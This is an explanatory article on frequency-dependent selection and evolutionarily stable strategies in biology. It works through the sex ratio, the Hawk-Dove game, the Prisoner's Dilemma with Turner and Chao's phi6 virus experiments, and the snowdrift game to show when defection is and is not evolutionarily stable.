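# Frequency-dependent selection and whether defection is an evolutionarily stable strategy

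## What are frequency-dependent selection and an evolutionarily stable strategy?

Frequency-dependent selection is natural selection in which the success of a type depends on how common that type is. Plenty of adaptations do not work this way. For example, a streamlined body helps a fish swim whether or not other fish have one. But when animals fight over food or share the work of raising young, what works best for each depends on what the others are doing. Li Richter and Lehtonen (2023) point out in *Half a century of evolutionary games* that there may then be no obvious best thing to do.

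Biologists study such cases with evolutionary game theory. Mathematicians built ordinary game theory to analyse human conflicts, and it assumes that players reason about their own interests. The biological version drops that assumption. John Maynard Smith, the British biologist who did most to develop it, wrote in *Do Animals Respect Ownership?* (1989) that "natural selection replaces reason". A strategy is something an organism does, by inheritance or habit. The organism's payoff is what it gets from an encounter, and its fitness, or reproductive success, rises with its payoff.

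Cooperation is one of the theory's main subjects. A cooperator gives up some fitness to benefit others, while a defector, which biologists also call a cheat, takes the benefit without giving anything up. If cheating becomes less rewarding as cheats become common, because fewer cooperators remain to exploit, then cooperators might persist. This idea leads easily to the common claim that defection is not an "evolutionarily stable strategy". The claim is true in some games and false in others, and working out which requires a careful definition and some algebra.

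### The sex ratio: a case in which being rare pays

Most male northern elephant seals never mate. The species could apparently manage with far fewer males, yet it produces about as many sons as daughters, as many other species do. The British statistician and geneticist Ronald Fisher gave the best-known explanation in 1930.

Every offspring has one father and one mother, so the males of a generation together have exactly as many offspring as the females. Suppose 200 males and 100 females produce 600 young. The average female then has six offspring and the average male three, so a mother can expect twice as many grandchildren from a daughter as from a son. If the tendency to bear daughters is heritable, it spreads. As females become less rare, the advantage of bearing them shrinks, and it disappears when the sexes are equal in number. If females come to outnumber males, selection favors bearing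 sons. This holds even when a few males do nearly all the mating, because selection depends on the average number of offspring per son, and the chance that a son will leave a great many is included in that average even though he will probably leave none.

In Fisher's version of the argument, selection equalises parents' total expenditure on each sex, so if a son takes half as many resources to raise as a daughter, there should be two sons for every daughter. Gardner (2023), in *The rarer-sex effect*, adds the unstated condition that a little extra expenditure must bring the same proportional return from either sex. Gardner also shows that the argument predates Fisher. Charles Darwin published a version in 1871 but withdrew it from the next edition because he found the problem too intricate. Karl Düsing did the arithmetic of the previous paragraph in the 1880s. J. A. Cobb, a solicitor, set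 out nearly the modern argument in 1914. Gardner (2023), in *R. A. Fisher on J. A. Cobb’s The problem of the sex-ratio*, later established that Fisher knew of Cobb's paper.

Under negative frequency dependence, a type's fitness relative to its rivals falls as the type becomes more common. This may explain much of the visible variety in nature. For instance, some female damselflies have the colours of males. *Hypotheses for the Adaptive Maintenance of Phenotypic Polymorphisms* (Falk, Webster and Rubenstein, 2026) describes one proposed reason, that the disguise spares these females repeated matings that can last for hours. The disguise works only while disguised females are rare compared with real males, so neither kind of female would take over.

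Under positive frequency dependence, by contrast, a type does better as it becomes more common. Warning colours are the usual example. Predators learn to avoid a bright pattern that they meet often, but birds that have not yet learned to avoid a new pattern eat the poisonous insects that have it. A new pattern therefore tends to vanish while it is rare, even if it would protect the insects equally well once it was common.

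The sex ratio also shows that selection can settle at a point that is not good for the population. A colony of seals with fewer males and more females could produce more pups. Selection settles at an equal ratio because no individual parent gains by producing a different one.

### From payoffs to a rate of change

To analyze cooperation in the same way, we need to specify each type's payoffs. Suppose individuals meet in pairs and each either cooperates or defects. Game theorists have standard letters for the four possible payoffs.

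| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Payoff to a cooperator** | R | S |
| **Payoff to a defector** | T | P |

The letters stand for the reward for mutual cooperation (R), the "sucker's" payoff (S), the temptation to defect (T) and the punishment for mutual defection (P). The names come from the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which T is the largest payoff and S the smallest, but the letters can take any values.

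Now let x be the fraction of cooperators in a large, well-mixed population, that is, one in which partners meet at random. Everyone then has the same chance x of meeting a cooperator and the chance 1 − x of meeting a defector. Average payoffs are

W(C) = xR + (1 − x)S for a cooperator, and

W(D) = xT + (1 − x)P for a defector.

Subtracting the second from the first gives the quantity that decides who gains:

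W(C) − W(D) = x(R − T) + (1 − x)(S − P).

The first term compares the two types when they meet a cooperator, and the second when they meet a defector. Each term is weighted by how often such meetings happen. Background fitness shared by both types cancels out.

The derivation in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) gets from fitness to change by following one generation. If cooperators have 10 per cent more offspring than the average individual, their share of the next generation is 10 per cent larger. Writing W̄ for the average fitness of the population, the new share is xW(C)/W̄, and the change in the share is x(W(C) − W̄)/W̄. When the changes are small one can treat time as continuous. One can also drop the W̄ underneath, which affects the speed of the change and not its direction. What remains is the replicator equation, which the mathematicians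 Peter Taylor and Leo Jonker introduced in 1978:

dx/dt = x[W(C) − W̄].

In words, a type's share grows at a rate equal to its fitness minus the population average. Since W̄ = xW(C) + (1 − x)W(D), the equation for two types becomes

dx/dt = x(1 − x)[x(R − T) + (1 − x)(S − P)].

The factor x(1 − x) is zero when one type is absent, because selection cannot introduce a missing type. Otherwise it is positive, so the sign of the term in square brackets alone determines whether cooperators increase or decrease. The equation assumes that the population is large enough for chance effects to average out and that offspring behave as their parents did. It applies equally well to habits that people copy from those who are more successful.

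### The four outcomes

The bracket is a straight line in x, so it can cross zero at most once, and its values at the two ends show whether it changes sign in between. When almost everyone cooperates (x close to 1), it is about R − T, so rare defectors increase if T is greater than R. When almost everyone defects (x close to 0), it is about S − P, so rare cooperators increase if S is greater than P. Biologists call the increase of an initially very rare type an invasion.

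The two signs can combine in four ways. The numbers in the table are invented for illustration, and each row has the same four payoffs (0, 1, 3 and 5) in a different arrangement.

| T − R | S − P | Example (R, S, T, P) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| positive | negative | 3, 0, 5, 1 | Defectors take over from any starting mix |
| negative | positive | 5, 1, 3, 0 | Cooperators take over from any starting mix |
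| positive | positive | 3, 1, 5, 0 | Each type invades the other, and they coexist |
| negative | negative | 5, 0, 3, 1 | Neither invades the other; the starting mix decides |

In the last two rows the line crosses zero at some mixture of the types. There x(T − R) = (1 − x)(S − P), which gives

x* = (S − P) / ((S − P) + (T − R)).

For the third row this is 1/(1 + 2), or one third. With one cooperator for every two defectors, both types average 5/3. If chance pushes cooperators above a third, they do worse than defectors and decline, and if it pushes them below, they do better and recover. The mixture is a coexistence equilibrium, similar to the balance of the sexes. The snowdrift game has this pattern of payoffs. This equilibrium is also poor for the population, since cooperators alone would average 3.

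The formula also gives one third for the fourth row, but here both differences are negative, so the equilibrium is unstable. With this positive frequency dependence, cooperators take over the population if their frequency starts above one third and die out if it starts below.

In the first row, which has the payoffs of a Prisoner's Dilemma, the bracket works out to −(1 + x). Defectors are ahead by almost 2 when they are rare and by only about 1 when they are nearly everyone. Defection therefore loses some of its advantage as it becomes common, which is negative frequency dependence by any ordinary definition. Cooperators still die out, because defectors stay ahead at every frequency. For cooperators to persist, defectors must do worse than the cooperators around them when defection is common, not just worse than they did when they were rare.

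### The definition of an evolutionarily stable strategy

A strategy is an evolutionarily stable strategy (ESS) if, once everyone uses it, no rare alternative can invade or replace it by drift, which is change in a type's share through luck alone. In *The Theory of Games and the Evolution of Animal Conflicts*, Maynard Smith (1974) expressed this as two conditions by considering a population with a common strategy and a mutant one.

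Call the common strategy I and the mutant J, and write E(I, J) for the payoff to I against J. If mutants make up a small fraction ε of the population, the fitnesses are

W(I) = (1 − ε)E(I, I) + εE(I, J)

W(J) = (1 − ε)E(J, I) + εE(J, J).

When ε is tiny the first terms decide, because nearly every opponent plays I. Only if those terms are equal do the rare meetings with mutants count. So I is an ESS if, for every alternative J, one of the following holds:

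1. E(I, I) > E(J, I), meaning that I does better against itself than the mutant does against it; or
2. E(I, I) = E(J, I) and E(I, J) > E(J, J), meaning that the two tie against I, but I does better against the mutant than the mutant does against its own kind.

For the cooperation game with only two pure strategies, this makes Defect an ESS if P > S, or if P = S and T > R. Cooperate is an ESS if R > T, or if R = T and S > P. In the table above, Defect is an ESS in the first row, Cooperate in the second, neither in the third and both in the fourth.

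The second condition is what separates an ESS from the older idea of a Nash equilibrium, after the mathematician John Nash. In a Nash equilibrium each player's strategy is a best reply to the other's, so nobody gains by switching. But a player might switch and lose nothing, and in a population that is dangerous. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the problem with this small game, whose entries are the payoffs to the strategy on the left:

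| | Against A | Against B |
|---|---|---|
| **A** | 2 | 1 |
| **B** | 1 | 1 |

If both players use B, neither can improve on a payoff of 1 by switching, so B against B is a Nash equilibrium. A few A players in a population of B get 1 against B, the same as B gets, so while they are very rare there is almost no selection for or against them. A is then a neutral mutant, whose numbers drift by chance. Once A players are common enough to meet one another, they get 2 from those meetings. When A makes up a fraction ε of the population, its average payoff is 1 + ε, while B still gets 1, so A takes over. B meets the first half of condition 2 but fails the second, because it gets only 1 against A, while A gets 2 against itself.

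An ESS is guaranteed to resist only a sufficiently small number of mutants. In the fourth row of the earlier table Defect is an ESS, but cooperators will displace it if they arrive as 40 per cent of the population. The definition also covers only one kind of mutant at a time, and two kinds that arrive together can sometimes invade when neither could alone. Some games have no ESS. John Haigh, a mathematician at the University of Sussex, showed in an appendix to the 1974 paper that a game with two pure strategies always has one (barring complete ties between payoffs), but a game with three may not. In Rock-Scissors-Paper, for example, each strategy loses to another. A simulated population playing a three-strategy game without an ESS went round in cycles.

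### Where the idea came from

The ESS began as an attempt to explain why animals hold back when they fight. Male snakes of many species wrestle without using their fangs, and mule deer crash antlers but will not strike an opponent that turns its side. In the 1960s most biologists explained such restraint as good for the species. George Price, an American polymath, looked instead for a benefit to the individual animal. In August 1968 he sent the journal *Nature* a manuscript called "Antlers, Intraspecific Combat, and Altruism", which the historian Oren Harman later rediscovered and described in *Birth of the first ESS* (2011).

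Maynard Smith refereed Price's manuscript, liked it and asked for cuts, but Price set it aside. Grodwohl and Parker (2023), in *The early rise and spread of evolutionary game theory*, recount how Maynard Smith then published a short account of the method in a 1972 book, crediting Price, who was "better at having ideas than at publishing them". The next year, Maynard Smith and Price (1973) published *The Logic of Animal Conflict*, in which they named the sex-ratio work of Robert MacArthur and William Hamilton as one source of the ESS concept. Hamilton had already written in 1967 of an "unbeatable" sex ratio, so the ESS comes fairly directly from the argument about sons and daughters.

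Most of the 1973 paper is a computer simulation of five fighting strategies, including Hawk, Mouse and Retaliator. Hawk always fights dangerously, while Mouse never does and runs away if its opponent does. Retaliator fights by the conventions until its opponent escalates, then hits back. The simulation awarded 60 points for a win and subtracted 100 for a serious injury, with smaller amounts for scratches and for time saved, and ran 2,000 contests for each pairing. Hawks averaged −19.5 against each other, while a Mouse among Hawks averaged 19.5, so Mice could invade a population of Hawks. Retaliators averaged 29.0 against each other, and no other strategy did better against them. Maynard Smith and Price concluded that Retaliator was an ESS and that individual selection alone could account for limited fighting.

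Retaliator did not quite meet their own second condition for an evolutionarily stable strategy. Neither Mouse nor Retaliator ever starts a dangerous fight, so each averages 29.0 against either type. Mice can therefore become more common by drift, and by the paper's own calculation, once they pass 7 per cent, a fifth strategy, which probes for weak opponents, replaces Retaliator as the main type. Leimar and McNamara (2023) report in *Game theory in biology* that other researchers soon questioned the numerical result. The concept remained in use despite the problems with its first example. Maynard Smith gave a fuller analysis in 1974, Taylor and Jonker added the dynamics in 1978, and Maynard Smith brought the field together in his 1982 book *Evolution and the Theory of Games*.

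### Hawk-Dove and mixed strategies

Most people now first learn a simpler example, the Hawk-Dove game, in which two animals contest a resource worth V. A Hawk fights until it wins or gets hurt, and a Dove retreats from any attack. An injury lowers an animal's payoff by C, which does not stand for cooperators here. Maynard Smith introduced the game in 1976, according to *Evolutionarily stable strategy analysis and its links to demography and genetics*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy places it in the 1973 paper, but Leimar and McNamara point out that it is not there.

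| | Against Hawk | Against Dove |
|---|---|---|
| **Hawk** | (V − C)/2 | V |
| **Dove** | 0 | V/2 |

Two Hawks are equally likely to win the prize or suffer the injury, two Doves share the prize, and a Hawk takes everything from a Dove. If V is greater than C, fighting is worth the risk and Hawk is an ESS. If C is greater than V, a lone Hawk among Doves gets V while the Doves get V/2, and a lone Dove among Hawks gets nothing, which is better than the Hawks' negative average. Each strategy can therefore invade the other, as in the third row of the table of outcomes, with Dove in the place of the cooperator.

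Let h be the share of Hawks. A Hawk's average payoff minus a Dove's is then (V − hC)/2, which is zero when h = V/C. If the prize adds V = 40 to a payoff and an injury subtracts C = 100, the population settles at 40 per cent Hawks. Hawks and Doves both average 12 at that point, compared with 20 in a population of only Doves.

There are two ways for a population to show 40 per cent hawkish behaviour, and Maynard Smith drew attention to both in 1974. It might contain two kinds of animal, 40 per cent of them lifelong Hawks and the rest lifelong Doves. Or every animal might be alike and play Hawk at random in 40 per cent of its contests. The second is a mixed strategy, and it is an ESS. Against an opponent that plays Hawk with probability V/C, Hawk and Dove pay the same, so every possible mutant ties with the common strategy and the second condition has to decide. Take a mutant that plays Hawk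 with some other probability q. Against this mutant, the common strategy earns more than the mutant earns against itself, by

(V/C − q)(V − qC)/2 = (C/2)(V/C − q)².

The right-hand side contains a square, so it is positive for every q other than V/C. Mutants that are more or less aggressive than the V/C strategy therefore cannot invade.

When each individual is a Hawk or a Dove for life, by contrast, neither strategy is an ESS, because each can invade a population of the other. The mixture of the two is stable. Grodwohl and Parker recall that early researchers were unsure whether a mixed ESS described a population or an individual. If defection is not an ESS, then a population of defectors cannot keep out every rare alternative. The newcomers may replace the defectors or live beside them, and cooperation may also fail to be an ESS in the same game.

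In both kinds of mixture, the alternatives should earn equal payoffs, which biologists can check in the field. Jane Brockmann, Alan Grafen and Richard Dawkins tested this in the 1970s on golden digger wasps, whose females sometimes move into a burrow that another has dug and stocked. If founding and joining were two strategies in balance, founders and joiners should have done equally well, but Grodwohl and Parker report that founders did about twice as well. Brockmann's team then supposed that a wasp entering a burrow cannot tell whether it has an owner, so its real choice is between digging a burrow and entering any burrow it finds. The new model fitted the wasps of New Hampshire but not those of Michigan.

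## Is defection evolutionarily stable in the Prisoner's Dilemma?

Defection is the only evolutionarily stable strategy if partners meet once and at random, and each can only cooperate, defect or choose between the two by chance.

A Prisoner's Dilemma is any game in which T > R > P > S. *Models of cooperation based on the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Snowdrift game* (Doebeli and Hauert, 2005) uses the simplest version, in which a cooperator gives up c to give its partner a larger benefit b. Two cooperators get b − c each, and two defectors get nothing. When a defector meets a cooperator, the defector gets b and the cooperator loses c.

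To prove that Defect is an ESS, compare it with a mutant J that cooperates with probability q, where q is anything above 0. A mutant with q = 1 always cooperates. Against a defector, J gets S when it cooperates and P when it does not, so

E(J, Defect) = qS + (1 − q)P = P − q(P − S).

A defector gets P against another defector. Since P is greater than S, every possible mutant J gets less than P against a defector, so Defect meets the first ESS condition. The second condition applies only to ties, which never arise here. Defect is therefore a strict Nash equilibrium, meaning that anyone who switches does worse, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that every strict Nash equilibrium is an ESS.

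The proof uses only P > S, not the gain from exploiting a cooperator, T − R. A population of only defectors is stable even though it has nobody to exploit, because the first cooperator to appear would lose fitness by cooperating and get nothing back.

The other inequality, T > R, rules out every other strategy as an ESS. When both inequalities hold, a defector earns more than a cooperator against any partner, so defectors can invade any population that cooperates even some of the time. T > R also makes defection unusually robust for an ESS. Cooperators decline even if they start as 99 per cent of the population, and several kinds of partial cooperator cannot invade even if they arrive together.

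These results depend on the conditions stated at the start. They do not cover partners that meet repeatedly and respond to each other's behaviour, or cooperators that meet one another more often than they would by chance.

### Why running out of cooperators does not stop defectors

A popular argument seems to show that defection cannot be stable. Defectors benefit by exploiting cooperators, so they have fewer to exploit as they spread. According to this argument, defection must therefore eventually stop being advantageous, and cooperators will recover.

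It is true that defectors exploit cooperators and that cooperators become scarce. The conclusion does not follow, because the argument runs together three different effects of an increase in defectors:

- Defectors' own payoff falls.
- Defectors' lead over cooperators may shrink.
- Defectors' lead may change sign, so that cooperators do better.

Cooperators survive only if the defectors' fitness advantage becomes a disadvantage, because selection depends on how defectors fare relative to cooperators in the same population. A fall in defectors' fitness as cooperators become scarce is not enough, since cooperators lose fitness too.

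The algebra separates the three effects. A defector's average payoff, xT + (1 − x)P, falls as x falls in every Prisoner's Dilemma, because T is greater than P. Reversing the signs in the earlier equation gives the defectors' lead:

W(D) − W(C) = x(T − R) + (1 − x)(P − S).

As defectors spread, their payoff lead over cooperators moves from T − R towards P − S. It shrinks if T − R is larger and grows if P − S is larger. Both differences are positive in a Prisoner's Dilemma, and the lead is a weighted average of them, so it never reaches zero.

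Suppose cooperating gives the partner a benefit of b = 3 and lowers the cooperator's own payoff by c = 1. Everyone meets cooperators with the same probability x and so receives 3x on average. Cooperators end up with 3x − 1 and defectors with 3x. Defectors lead by 1 at every frequency of cooperators, because a shortage of cooperators lowers both payoffs equally. In general, the lead equals c, as Segredo-Otero and Sanjuán (2022) also find in *Cooperative Virus-Virus Interactions*.

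By contrast, defectors lead by 1 + x in the first row of the earlier table of outcomes, where T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0. Cooperators in that game average 3x and defectors average 1 + 4x.

| Share of cooperators | Cooperators' payoff | Defectors' payoff | Defectors' lead | Population mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **b = 3, c = 1** | | | | |
| 90% | 1.7 | 2.7 | 1 | 1.8 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 1.0 |
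| 10% | −0.7 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.2 |
| **T, R, P, S = 5, 3, 1, 0** | | | | |
| 90% | 2.7 | 4.6 | 1.9 | 2.89 |
| 50% | 1.5 | 3.0 | 1.5 | 2.25 |
| 10% | 0.3 | 1.4 | 1.1 | 1.29 |

(A negative payoff is a deduction from an individual's background fitness, so a cooperator that gets −0.7 may still reproduce.)

Defectors' lead over cooperators can also grow as defectors spread. If T = 5, R = 4, P = 2 and S = 0, defectors' average payoff falls from 5 to 2, but their lead rises from 1 to 2. A fall in defectors' average payoff therefore does not show whether their lead is shrinking.

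A shrinking lead does slow the takeover. Under the replicator equation, the ratio of cooperators to defectors declines at a rate equal to the lead. When b = 3 and c = 1, the ratio halves every 0.69 units of time, however many cooperators remain. In the second game, it halves about every 0.35 units while defectors are rare and about every 0.69 once they are common, so the decline slows but never stops.

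The lead changes sign only if we change the game. Suppose that in the first example two defectors who meet harm each other, so that each gets −2 instead of 0. Defectors then average 5x − 2 and cooperators still average 3x − 1, so the defectors' lead is 2x − 1. Defectors are ahead when cooperators are in the majority and behind when cooperators are in the minority, so the population settles at half and half. Segredo-Otero and Sanjuán describe this change as turning a Prisoner's Dilemma into a snowdrift game. The popular argument is right about this game, but only because S is now greater than P, meaning that a cooperator among defectors gets −1 while the defectors get −2.

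### How selection can make everyone worse off

Defection can be stable even though it is bad for the population, which is another reason some people doubt its stability. As defectors take over, the mean payoff falls from 2 to 0 in the first game, where it is 2x, and from 3 to 1 in the second, where it is 1 + 3x − x². Defectors still do better than cooperators throughout this decline.

Defection can spread even though it lowers mean fitness. When b = 3 and c = 1, an individual that defects saves 1 and deprives its partner of 3. In a well-mixed population, that partner is as likely to be a cooperator as anyone else's partner, so the loss falls on both types in proportion to their numbers and does not affect which type spreads. The saving goes entirely to the defector, so defectors become more common. The evolutionary biologist Paul Turner, replying to a reader of American Scientist, called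 the resulting drop in mean fitness surprising "in a Darwinian sense".

The mean payoff can rise before it falls. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's definition of the game also requires R to exceed the average of T and S, and the encyclopedia notes that many discussions omit this condition. If the condition fails, the first few defectors gain more than their partners lose, so the mean rises for a time. The population still ends at P, which is lower than R.

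Huang, Werner and Traulsen (2012), in *The impact of random frequency-dependent mutations on the average population fitness*, used a model with random mutant payoffs to study how often a mutant that takes over might lower a population's average fitness in nature. Let θ be the probability that any one of the new payoffs is higher than what the original type gets among its own kind. Of the mutants that take over, a fraction (1 − θ)² lower the population's average fitness. If θ is 0.1, that is 81 per cent of them. This probably overstates the problem, since the model draws each payoff independently. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that a real mutant's payoffs against different opponents are likely to be correlated, which would bring the results closer to the familiar picture of steadily rising average fitness.

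### Three meanings of "defection is not an ESS"

People sometimes say that defection is not an ESS in a cooperative population. Taken literally, this is a confusion, because a cooperative population is a test of whether cooperation is an ESS. But there are at least three sensible things that the speaker might mean:

- Rare defectors cannot invade a population of cooperators. This is true if R > T.
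- Defectors can invade but cannot take over. This is true if T > R and S > P.
- Rare cooperators can invade a population of defectors. This is true if S > P.

(These conditions leave aside ties between payoffs.) Here is how each statement fares in the four possible outcomes of a game with two strategies.

| Outcome | Rare defectors cannot invade | Defectors invade but do not take over | Rare cooperators can invade | Is Defect an ESS? |
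|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defectors take over | False | False | False | Yes |
| Cooperators take over | True | False | True | No |
| The types coexist | False | True | True | No |
| The starting mix decides | True | False | False | Yes |

All three statements are false in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Only the statement that rare cooperators can invade would, if true, mean that defection is not an ESS. The last two columns always have opposite values.

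The bottom row is the easiest to get wrong. Suppose a biologist adds a few defectors to a colony of cooperators and watches them die out. The experiment shows only that cooperation resists defection. It doesn't show that defection is not evolutionarily stable, because defection may resist cooperation equally well. To find out, the biologist would have to add a few cooperators to a colony of defectors.

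It is safer to infer that defection is not an ESS if defectors invade and then stall at an intermediate frequency. In a game between pairs with fixed payoffs, they can stall only if cooperators do better than defectors when cooperators are rare, which means that defection is not an ESS. When larger groups share a benefit, payoffs can change nonlinearly with the frequency of defectors, and this inference may fail.

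### A Prisoner's Dilemma in a virus

All four payoffs are hard to measure in most animals. Turner and Lin Chao measured them in a virus, in an experiment that began with a question about sex.

Their virus was phi6, a phage (a virus that infects bacteria) that carries its genes on three separate pieces of RNA. When several phi6 viruses enter the same bacterium, their offspring can inherit a mixture of pieces, and Turner and Chao wanted to know whether this mixing speeds up adaptation. Singhal, Balitactac and colleagues describe the design in *Experimental Evolution Studies in Φ6 Cystovirus* (2024). Three lines of virus evolved for 250 generations with five viruses for every bacterial cell. Three others evolved with one virus for every 500 cells. If viruses enter cells at random, more than 99 per cent of the viruses in the crowded lines shared a cell with others, while nearly all of those in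 the sparse lines had a cell to themselves.

The sparse lines became fitter in both environments. The crowded lines became fitter only in crowded conditions and did poorly when they had to infect cells alone. Besides allowing sex, crowding let viruses use each other's proteins inside a shared cell, so a virus could gain an advantage by making fewer proteins and taking more. Turner and Chao regarded such a virus as a defector and its more productive ancestor as a cooperator.

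In 1999 they estimated the payoffs by making a virus called phiH2, from one of the crowded lines, compete with its ancestor at five viruses per cell. The starting mixtures were 10 to 90 per cent phiH2. They measured its relative fitness by how much the ratio of phiH2 to the ancestor changed over a round of growth, with 1 meaning a tie. A straight line fitted to the results gave a relative fitness of 1.99 when phiH2 was very rare and 1.28 when it was almost the whole population. A virus from another crowded line gave nearly the same result.

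These competitions showed how the two types compared within a mixture, but not whether a population of phiH2 was worse off than a population of ancestors. To test this, Turner and Chao let each type infect a separate batch of bacteria and mixed the batches before the cells burst, so that the two types competed without sharing a cell. PhiH2 had a fitness of only 0.83, relative to 1 for the ancestor. The last payoff is the ancestor's when phiH2 is common. PhiH2 gets 0.83 in that case, which is 1.28 times what the ancestor gets, so the ancestor's payoff is 0.83 divided by 1.28, or 0.65.

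| | Among ancestors | Among phiH2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Payoff to the ancestor (cooperator)** | R = 1 | S = 0.65 |
| **Payoff to phiH2 (defector)** | T = 1.99 | P = 0.83 |

The payoffs are ordered as in a Prisoner's Dilemma. As the defector spreads, its lead shrinks from 0.99 to 0.18 but does not disappear. *Experimental Demonstration of the Prisoner's Dilemma*, a textbook note on the experiment, concludes that phiH2 is an ESS despite the negative frequency dependence.

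The evidence for this is fairly good. The inequality that makes defection stable, P > S, requires only that the 1.28 be greater than 1, and the confidence band around the fitted line stayed above 1 at every frequency. The claim that defectors are worse off together depends on the 0.83, which had a standard error of 0.05. Somewhat oddly, T and S average 1.32, more than R. Taken at face value, the estimates imply that mean fitness would have risen to about 1.13 before falling to 0.83 as defectors spread. Turner and Chao tested phiH2 against only one alternative, its own ancestor, whereas an ESS has to resist every alternative that might arise.

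Dennehy and Turner (2004), in *Reduced fecundity is the cost of cheating in RNA virus ϕ6*, later followed infections by phiH2 alone and found that each infected cell released fewer new viruses than a cell infected by the ancestor. The cells also took longer to burst, so phiH2 does not produce fewer offspring in exchange for producing them sooner. How phiH2 outcompetes the ancestor in a shared cell is still uncertain. Its genome may have a better chance of getting into the protein shells that both types help to build, but Singhal and colleagues report that nobody has confirmed this.

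### Escape from the dilemma

Turner and Chao returned to phi6 in *Escape from Prisoner's Dilemma in RNA phage Phi6* (2003). They propagated the ancestor under strictly clonal conditions, so viruses no longer shared a cell with unrelated competitors. A virus that made plenty of protein now benefited only its own descendants, and more cooperative viruses evolved. Turner and Chao then made these viruses compete with selfish ones and predicted from the results that the two types would coexist.

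The outcome changed because the competitors changed, not because defectors ran out of cooperators to exploit. The defectors of 1999 kept their advantage as they became common, and their ancestors could not reinvade. Coexistence requires S > P, so the new cooperators must have been able to increase among defectors, which the old ones could not do. Turner and Chao concluded that the payoff matrix of phi6 "is not a constant", so the same kind of virus can be in a Prisoner's Dilemma with one rival and a different game with another.

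Chao and Elena (2017), in *Nonlinear trade-offs allow the cooperation game to evolve from Prisoner's Dilemma*, offer a model of how payoffs might change in this way. Each virus divides its effort between copying its own genome and making proteins that every virus in the cell can use. A virus alone in a cell does best to divide its effort equally. If m viruses share the cell, the stable strategy is to spend a fraction 1 − 1/m on copying. With five viruses that is 80 per cent, and the cell produces only 40 per cent as many offspring as it could. The viruses are in a Prisoner's Dilemma whenever m is at least three. (The model is of an idealised virus, and phiH2's measured loss of 17 per cent was much milder.)

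The outcome is different if a defector can also lose genes. A virus that makes no protein does not need the genes for it, and losing them makes the virus shorter and quicker to copy. In the model, if this speeds up a defector's copying enough, the population splits into extreme defectors and extreme cooperators, which coexist. With five viruses per cell, a one-fifteenth increase in copying speed is enough.

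Such viruses exist. They are called defective interfering particles, and they arise readily in laboratory populations where many viruses share each cell. A cell that contains only defective viruses produces no offspring, so P is zero, but a complete virus that shares a cell with them still leaves some. Domingo-Calap, Mora-Quilis and Sanjuán (2020), in *Social Bacteriophages*, point out that defective viruses can therefore never fully displace complete ones. PhiH2 could displace its ancestor because it was a milder cheat that could still reproduce without other viruses to exploit.

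## In which games do cooperators do better when defectors are common?

When defectors are common, cooperators do better than defectors in any game where the payoff for cooperating with a defector (S) is greater than the payoff for mutual defection (P). This can happen when a cooperator gets a share of the benefit it produces.

The standard example is the snowdrift game, which biologists usually trace to a 1986 book by the economist Robert Sugden. A snowdrift blocks a road, and two drivers are stuck on opposite sides of it. Each can shovel or stay in the car. Getting home adds b to each driver's payoff, and the work of clearing the road subtracts a total of c. If both drivers shovel, they share the work, and if only one shovels, that driver does all of it. If neither shovels, both stay stuck.

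| | Partner shovels | Partner stays in the car |
|---|---|---|
| **Payoff for shovelling (cooperating)** | R = b − c/2 | S = b − c |
| **Payoff for staying in the car (defecting)** | T = b | P = 0 |

If b > c, the ranking is T > R > S > P. The Prisoner's Dilemma has the same ranking with the last two payoffs swapped. In its simple version, a cooperator that meets a defector gets nothing for its effort, but here the lone shoveller still gets home.

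### Why each type can invade the other

In a population of defectors everyone gets 0, and a rare cooperator gets b − c, which is more. In a population of cooperators everyone gets b − c/2, and a rare defector gets b, which is also more. So neither pure strategy is an ESS. This is the clearest case in which the common claim about defection is true, because cooperators can invade a population of defectors without finding each other, remembering past encounters or punishing anyone.

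The average payoffs in a well-mixed population are

W(C) = x(b − c/2) + (1 − x)(b − c) = b − c + xc/2

W(D) = xb.

They are equal when b − c = x(b − c/2), which gives the equilibrium share of cooperators:

x* = (b − c)/(b − c/2) = 1 − c/(2b − c).

Suppose b = 3 and c = 2. Cooperators then average 1 + x and defectors average 3x, so their payoffs are equal at x = 0.5.

| Share of cooperators | Cooperators' payoff | Defectors' payoff | Population mean |
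|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 | 0.3 | 0.38 |
| 30% | 1.3 | 0.9 | 1.02 |
| 50% | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.50 |
| 70% | 1.7 | 2.1 | 1.82 |
| 90% | 1.9 | 2.7 | 1.98 |

If only 10 per cent of the population cooperate, cooperators' payoff is 0.8 higher than defectors' and their share rises. Under the replicator equation it reaches 19 per cent after one unit of time, 28 per cent after two and 45 per cent after five. If 90 per cent cooperate instead, defectors' payoff is 0.8 higher, and the cooperators' share falls to 81, 72 and 55 per cent at the same times. The population returns to half and half from either side, slowing as the difference in payoffs shrinks.

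The popular argument that defectors must eventually run out of cooperators to exploit works in this game. Both types lose when cooperators become scarce, as they do in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but here defectors lose more. A defector gets home only if its partner shovels, whereas a cooperator always gets home and its partner affects only how much it has to shovel. When the share of cooperators falls from 90 to 10 per cent, a defector's expected payoff falls by 2.4 and a cooperator's by 0.8.

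### The price of coexistence

At equilibrium everyone averages 1.5, but everyone would get 2 if all cooperated. The mixture is stable without being efficient, and selection limits defectors without removing them. Hauert, in *Mathematical Models of Cooperation*, calls the snowdrift game a "relaxed" social dilemma for this reason. (A social dilemma is a situation in which individuals do best by defecting on others, although a group of cooperators does better than a group of defectors.)

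The population loses payoff only through pairs in which nobody shovels. Two drivers get a total of 2b − c if at least one shovels, however they divide the work, and nothing if neither does. When partners meet at random, (1 − x)² of pairs are two defectors, so the population loses that fraction of the payoff it could have had. If half the population defects, it loses a quarter.

Selection makes this loss smaller or larger depending on how common cooperators are at the start. The mean payoff rises from 0.38 to 1.5 if cooperators start at 10 per cent of the population, and falls from 1.98 to 1.5 if they start at 90 per cent.

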